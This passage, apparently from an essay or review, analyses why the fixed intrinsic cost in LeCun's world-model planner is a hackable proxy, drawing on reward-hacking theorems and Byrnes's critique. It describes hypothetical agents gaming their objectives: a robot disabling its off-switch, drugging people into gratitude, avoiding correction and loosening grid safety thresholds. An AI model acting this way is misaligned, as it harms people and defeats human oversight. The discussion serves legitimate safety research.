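The target zₜ₊₁ in this formula is still the outcome of the original action, so the predictor learns to ignore small changes, including some that matter, such as the last centimetre between a knife and a hand. This smooths the cost and removes many false dips, but it does not train the model to predict what happens after an unusual action. It also protects only against changes of the size used in training, and a planner that searches more widely can go beyond that range. Tian and colleagues point out that attackers have repeatedly got past defences for image classifiers by designing attacks against those defences. Adversarial training may well increase the search needed to find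 a plan the model wrongly rates as good, but nobody has shown that it eliminates such plans.

### Limits on the search

The remaining option is to search less. On Wall, stopping CEM early raised success from 0.39 to 0.56, with the number of rounds chosen on separate problems. But early stopping also makes the planner less able to find good plans, and it doesn't help with errors that appear in the first few rounds.

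Restricting where the planner searches works better. Liu, Fang and colleagues train a network on recorded behaviour to propose plans for a given goal. They adjust each proposal with at most a few gradient steps, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original, and use the world model to pick the best one. In the maze, success rose from 67.6% to 89.1%, with 26 times less computation. In a test on one model, two gradient steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, but twenty steps raised it only to 90.7%.

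Both planners used the same predictor. It ranked the proposed plans fairly well, with a correlation of 0.28 between predicted and true results, and these plans resembled its training data. The long gradient search optimised plans against the predictor, and for those plans the correlation was −0.03, so the predictions were useless.

Similar restrictions help other planners. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies a two-level version of LeWorldModel in which the upper level searches over compressed action sequences. Keeping that search near sequences found in real data raised the success rate from 38.7% to 48.7% for goals 50 steps away, and from 15.3% to 32.7% for goals 75 steps away. In *Skill-JEPA* (2026), the planner searches over skills learned from data. At the longest distance, taking the best of 9,000 initial samples was the best method or close to it on three of the tasks, so the repeated rounds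 of a normal search added little there.

More search sometimes helps. When Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many candidates, DINO-WM solved 70 of 96 problems instead of 62 on Push-T, where prediction errors are small. On Meta-World, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks but the true cost on fewer than half of them. Far from the goal, where latent distance barely changes, even small errors could determine how the candidates rank.

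Of these defences, restricting the search depends least on the planner being weak, provided that the restriction is a hard limit and not another penalty to trade off against the cost. More computation then only lets the planner compare more plans of a familiar kind. The model can still rate those plans wrongly, but its errors should be smaller. However, the robot's behaviour then depends heavily on the recordings that define what is familiar. In one test, Jia and colleagues took the 30 most relevant demonstrations for each of 168 new Meta-World tasks. The robot solved at most 87 tasks when it used the world model and its fixed cost to choose among the demonstrations, but 127 when it used neither and carried out the average of the 30.

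## Why a cost on accurate features is still a proxy

If the encoder keeps everything that matters, the latents never drift, and every prediction for the chosen plan comes true, the kitchen robot brings about the outcome with the lowest cost. The designers will want that outcome only if the fifth premise also holds, that low cost on the real state is what they want. A hand-written cost is almost certainly a proxy, because it covers a few measurable quantities and people care about far more than that. Better encoders and predictors don't fix this, because they only make the robot better at reaching states with a low cost.

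### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a strict standard for a safe proxy. They work with rewards instead of costs. For a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

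J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy can never lower the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable:

clean the attic: proxy 1, true 1

clean the bedroom and the kitchen: proxy 0, true 2

A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Wrong weights can do as much damage as omissions. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 for each, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth more. If the kitchen is worth only 2, equal weights are harmless.

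The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random:

clean the kitchen for certain: proxy 0, true 1

toss a coin, then clean the attic or nothing: proxy 0.5, true 0.5

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and sets of policies that leave room for small changes in every direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies, including those that randomise, qualifies. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score also qualifies, so considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help.

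The proof relies on an expected total being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. With two different sets of weights, some small trade, a little less of one thing for a little more of another, raises one total and lowers the other. If the set of policies allows every small change, it allows that trade.

A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. LeCun's planner falls outside this exception, even though it commits to one definite sequence of actions, because a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. A robot that can clean half the attic faces the same tradeoff as one that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean it. However, the impossibility theorem for randomized policies doesn't strictly cover continuous movements either.

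A hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice, however. It can count as hackable merely because it undervalues some very good behaviour that the robot would never discover. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety for almost any hand-written cost, but it doesn't show how often or how badly a particular cost will fail.

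### What the cost leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how badly optimisation can fail when a cost omits things people value. In the model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but physical limits force trade-offs, and the proxy includes only some attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the agent could otherwise trade what is left of it for more of an included one.

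They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and quality into the proxy, since the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero:

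| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Somebody who watched only the first half of this process would conclude that the proxy works.

The loss has no limit if two further conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which steadily diminishing returns would ensure, given some technical assumptions. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough. Optimising any continuous proxy that omits an attribute and increases with the ones it includes then eventually pushes utility below any given level, whatever search method the agent uses. Real attributes often have a floor, so unlimited loss is an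 idealisation, but sacrificing an omitted attribute to improve the others is realistic. If the kitchen robot's cost covers dirt, collisions and battery charge but not noise, the robot does best by vacuuming at three in the morning, when nobody is in the way, even though the noise may wake people.

The robot could instead hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, but the robot would need a list of those attributes, which the designers failed to provide.

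Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the table, revenue and quality are the right attributes to pursue at first, because giving up a little diversity for them raises the total. At the midway stage, all four attributes are equally worth pursuing, and somebody should stop the system or change its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that well-chosen revisions guarantee improvement until this point, provided the agent wastes no resources and changes the world no faster than people can react.

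The need for revision is a problem for an immutable cost, which best suits the world as it was when the cost was written. The configurator in LeCun's design could make some revisions by changing the weights, but it cannot weight an attribute that has no term in the cost.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information about human preferences an objective must contain to be safe. It defines a consequentialist objective as one that scores outcomes, not the actions that produced them. LeCun's intrinsic cost is consequentialist when it scores states. The designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then finds the best policy for that objective.

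They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the results of two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective will rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Their follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), uses a world without the agent as the harmless reference point and interprets catastrophe as an agent undoing benefits that past human activity produced.

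The main theorem says that an objective that stays above the threshold V must carry at least this many bits of information about what people want:

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

Here ε is roughly the value of maximising a random objective. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. A small p makes the bound large, because the objective must identify many good outcomes in case the first ones are impossible.

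With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A cost function of 10,000 lines with 50 characters each is far too short, since it holds at most 4 million bits. If p is one in a million, the bound drops to 2.3 million bits, and the same program would be long enough. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that a single outcome would take terabytes to specify, and that there are perhaps millions or billions of such outcomes.

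The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one burnt-down kitchen is bad tells the agent nothing about whether another is. It also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what the agent can attain. A second theorem relaxes the first assumption by grouping outcomes with the same value into clusters, and p becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, assuming that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable.

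That assumption is doubtful. If one cluster is "everybody in the kitchen is unharmed", a capable robot can nearly always reach it. Then p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorems are a serious warning about objectives when what is learned from them does not carry over to new situations, but the case is much weaker for ordinary physical safety.

Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that runs the software of a power grid and whose objective is to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so the number of outages falls but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any particular failure they know about, but they worry that nobody can list all the failures in advance.

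*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also limits its claim. It shows that catastrophic proxies exist for a wide class of environments and tests, but not how likely they are. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that designers actually write, which the paper doesn't have.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If the harmless policies are not all equally good, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than the harmless reference point, however few bits the designers can supply. This supports restricting the planner's search even when its predictions are perfect, but it gives no method for finding the right limit.

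### Staying close to known behaviour

Work on correlated proxies tries to supply such a limit. It starts from a reference policy that behaves acceptably, such as recordings of people tidying a kitchen. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r across the situations that the reference policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues, who introduced the idea, define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. A proxy may rank many pairs of policies wrongly and still pass, as long as the final policy beats the reference.

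Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Let x be the new policy's average gain on the proxy over the reference, in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how differently the two policies behave. It adds up, over all combinations of state and action,

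(new share − reference share)² / reference share

The true reward then improves, again in standard deviations, by at least

r × x − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²)

With r = 0.9, x = 0.5 and χ² = 0.5, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.23. If the new policy carries a knife past people in 5% of its steps and the reference does so in 0.1%, that difference alone adds 2.4 to χ². The bound then falls to about −0.26, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. Policies that maximise this bound stay close to the reference unless the proxy is very reliable.

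Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their method in five environments and found that it had better worst-case returns than the earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, which subtracts a simpler penalty for leaving familiar behaviour.

The guarantee holds only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy sometimes visits. Outside them, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. This limitation matters for a robot that should find better ways of doing things than people have shown it.

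The method suits an immutable cost quite well, because the penalty limits the policy without changing the cost function. But it requires knowing r, or at least a safe underestimate of it, and estimating r takes human judgements of how good many ordinary situations are. For empathy, those judgements are as hard to obtain as the labels for a readout.

### Byrnes's argument against the cost module

The theorems concern proxies in general. Steven Byrnes examines the particular drives LeCun suggests, starting with hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot with a hunger drive has a high cost when its battery is low. If it predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by persuading them to, or by securing a power supply that nobody can refuse it. Pain gives it a similar reason to keep people from hurting it, and curiosity gives it a reason to keep them from confining it to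 a dull room.

This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay switched on and gain control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised it with LeCun in a 2019 exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell's example, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes, is an agent rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the agent off, but the agent can press a button that disables the person. If the penalty for failing to bring the coffee is 100 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, pressing the button avoids an expected penalty of 1. If pressing it carries no penalty, the best plan always includes it, however small the chance of being switched off.

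LeCun answered that the robot has no more reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, according to Parlons Futur, a French site that reprints the reply. His point is fair for a task that ends, but it doesn't apply to the intrinsic cost, because the agent is supposed to keep that cost low over the long run and its battery runs down again every day.

He added that only somebody "unbelievably stupid" would give a powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. In Russell's example, a penalty of 2 for pressing the button would be enough, but there the designer knows about the button. A household robot might have hundreds of ways to make itself harder to switch off, including some that seem harmless, such as parking behind the sofa.

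Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the inference from "control would be useful" to "the agent will seek control" in the standard statement of instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that a goal can be undesirable without being anywhere near the kind that leads an agent to disempower humanity. Byrnes's first step shows that the selfish drives push the agent in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show that they are strong. For example, a robot that sleeps next to its charger has very little to gain from a private power supply, and a modest cost on unusual behaviour would probably outweigh that gain.

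Byrnes next considers the drives that are supposed to have the opposite effect. LeCun mentions assigning a low cost to the joy, company and praise of nearby people, and a high cost to their pain. Byrnes guesses that engineers would build this with the same kind of frozen network that his imagined agent fooled with films. People would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on each of these, and the network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings.

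Suppose the agent then straps people into beds and keeps them on a drip of morphine and heroin, so that they are delirious and keep thanking it. The network would give joy, company and praise the highest scores and would detect no pain. If the encoder distinguishes a film from a person, the cost can use that distinction to penalize Byrnes's films of happy people. But with the drip, the latents can be perfectly accurate, because the people really are there, feel euphoric and say thank you. The cost is low because the designers did not include ratings for consent, health or whatever else people might want to do with their day.

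A designer who reads this example can add a term for drips. But the planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the lowest cost, so its search favors plans that exploit the next omission. Byrnes therefore calls the problem adversarial. The same problem affects the critic, which has to judge plans unlike anything in its experience. Byrnes concludes that nobody has written down a good intrinsic cost, though he does not claim that one is impossible. He also concludes that LeCun's few lines about empathy give no strong reason to expect a controllable or kind agent.

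### A television with random channels

Researchers have already built agents with curiosity, one of LeCun's drives. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, mostly video games, without any external reward. The agents earned a reward whenever they wrongly predicted the learned or random features of the next observation. This worked surprisingly well because new levels and rooms are hard to predict.

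Researchers put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. No model can predict a random channel, so the prediction error never goes away. Suppose a new corner of the maze gives a reward of 1 on the first visit, which halves on each later visit, while the television always gives 0.3. By the third visit, the corner is worth only 0.25, and the agent does better to stay at the television and change channels. In the experiment, the television drastically slowed the agents' progress through the maze, although some still learned to reach the goal in longer runs.

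Prediction error is a proxy for whether there is something to learn, but random events produce high error even when there is nothing left to learn. A better world model would not have helped, since even a perfect one cannot predict which image comes next.

Several fixes now exist. Later in 2018, Burda and colleagues rewarded errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, which always gives the same output for the same image. Their agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for requiring exploration. Savinov and colleagues rewarded only observations that take many steps to reach from those in the agent's memory, so changing a TV channel, which takes one step, earns no reward. In 2019, Pathak and colleagues rewarded disagreement among several predictors, which fades once they have all learned the average of the noise.

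The episode supports LeCun's view that engineers can find and fix bad drives. Here they did so by watching agents fail in a simulator, where failure did little harm, and then replacing the drive. An agent already at work with the old drive hard-wired would have kept changing channels.

### Gull chicks and red rods

There is a longer record of fixed drives in animals. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that a thin red rod with three white bands drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, because the animal responds to it more strongly than to the real thing. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that tried to brood a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

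Both drives are good proxies when there are no rods or giant eggs around. They fail when someone searches for objects that trigger them more strongly than natural ones do. Tinbergen did this search in his experiments with gulls, and a planner with an intrinsic cost does it on its own.

In 2009 Carel ten Cate re-examined Tinbergen's early experiments on the colour of the spot and found that a black spot had originally drawn more pecks than a red one. Tinbergen suspected that the chicks had tired of the red model, which they saw more often, so he adjusted the numbers. He gave the adjusted results in later accounts without explaining this. When ten Cate and colleagues repeated the test with equal exposure, the chicks did prefer red. This supported Tinbergen's conclusion, though his original evidence was weaker than readers of textbooks would have thought.

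Jack Hailman's experiments with laughing gulls in the 1960s matter more for LeCun's design. Newly hatched chicks pecked at crude models almost as readily as at realistic ones, but after about a week in the nest they preferred models that looked like their parents. So the drive that Tinbergen described as innate gets part of its accuracy from learning. LeCun's critic also learns, but it learns to predict the intrinsic cost, including its mistakes, so a critic trained on a cost that favours red rods would get better at finding red rods.

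### Laws, aircraft and added guardrails

In the 2019 exchange, LeCun said that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a mechanism for adding new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. He compared such guardrails with education and laws, which serve the same purpose for people.

The comparison to law is apt, but it is an argument against immutability, because legislatures amend laws when people find loopholes and judges apply them to cases nobody foresaw. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives to contracts, since people writing either must translate what they intend into terms somebody can implement. Contracts with gaps still work tolerably well, largely because courts and customs fill the gaps afterwards. Nothing comparable fills the gaps in a frozen cost, so the planner resolves every ambiguity in favour of the lowest cost.

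LeCun also draws a comparison with engineering. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he argued that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, yet turbojets became extremely reliable. In October 2026 he told Forlini that the year's incidents with rogue agents were "totally preventable". The history of the noisy television supports his view, as does the fact that many guardrails concern simple physical quantities. For example, testing will probably work well for a rule about moving an arm near a face.

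Still, unlike a turbojet, a planner runs a search that can find conditions its tests missed. When a new guardrail rules out one low-cost plan, the planner moves on to the plan with the next lowest cost, which may rely on another omission. Every patch helps, but a long run without failures is weaker evidence of reliability for a planner than for an engine, especially if the planner later gets a better model or more computing time.

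Whether engineers can refine the cost depends on what "immutable" means. In the 2022 paper, neither learning nor external modification can change the intrinsic cost, which is hard to reconcile with the mechanism for adding new terms that LeCun demanded in 2019. The two are compatible if engineers may change the cost between versions but not while a version is running. Any mistakes in a version's cost then remain until that version is replaced. This is a nuisance with a robot that vacuums at night. But later replacement is not an adequate safeguard if the first serious failure is irreversible, or if the agent can foresee the replacement and has a reason to avoid it, like the grid-world agent that kept away from the user who would have corrected it.

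A compromise would let people add penalties to a running system but never remove or weaken one. Since a penalty can only raise the cost, the agent could not benefit from tricking anybody into adding one. It might still benefit from stopping people from adding one, so the problem of correction would remain. Designers could also undo a bad penalty only by building a new version.

LeCun has suggested something similar for open-source systems. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he proposes a minimum set of guardrails that everybody would agree on, to which communities would add their own. Many more people would then be looking for omissions. But anybody who can run an open system on their own computer can probably also delete its guardrails, so the minimum set would remain only where users want it.

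### Leventov's modified design

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov accepts much of Byrnes's criticism and proposes changes to the design. The most concrete is an "Altruism Controller", which records how much the social and self-interested terms usually contribute to the cost in each kind of situation. For example, saving power normally dominates when a robot plans how to open a cupboard, but people's happiness should dominate when it plans the day. If a plan for the day suddenly scores well mainly because of battery charge or resources, the controller interrupts and makes the agent reconsider.

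This would catch some of the behaviour in Byrnes's first step, such as a day spent securing a power supply, but not the drip. The drip plan's low cost comes almost entirely from joy, company and praise, so the controller would classify it as unusually altruistic.

For cases like that, Leventov suggests adding parts to the critic that are trained to judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, psychology, science and other disciplines. He acknowledges that people disagree about these standards, that it is unclear whether a network can learn them from examples, and that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinions counted, he would have no idea what code to write. That objection is hard to answer, and it also applies to the original design. The proposal also moves much of the protection into trainable parts, which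 gives up most of what a fixed cost was supposed to provide.

### People as a precedent

Commenters under Byrnes's post asked why people do not have the same problem. Humans have innate drives they cannot rewrite, including hunger, pain and curiosity, and most of them behave decently. If evolution produced a workable intrinsic cost, engineers might be able to produce one too.

Byrnes largely agrees that this is possible. He estimates that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are. He argues that hunger, pain and curiosity cannot be what makes people kind, because people without a conscience have them too. He also thinks the drives may produce kindness only in someone who grows up with a human body in a human community, which would be hard to arrange for a machine.

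The human precedent has limits, even among decent people. Leventov points out that social media, pornography and cults exploit drives that evolved before they existed, and that individuals often cope badly. He expects society to need better rules and incentives for both people and machines. A planner that compares thousands of futures before each move can search for such stimuli far faster than any person has been able to.

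People also seem to have a protection that LeCun's planner lacks. Byrnes remarks that he is not trying to get heroin, although he knows what it would do to him. Someone who has never taken heroin judges the idea by learned attitudes, mostly unfavourable, and knowing that the drug feels good does not produce the feeling. LeCun's planner applies its hard-wired cost directly to the predicted state, so if it correctly predicts a room full of delirious, grateful people, it computes a low cost without ever having tried the drip.
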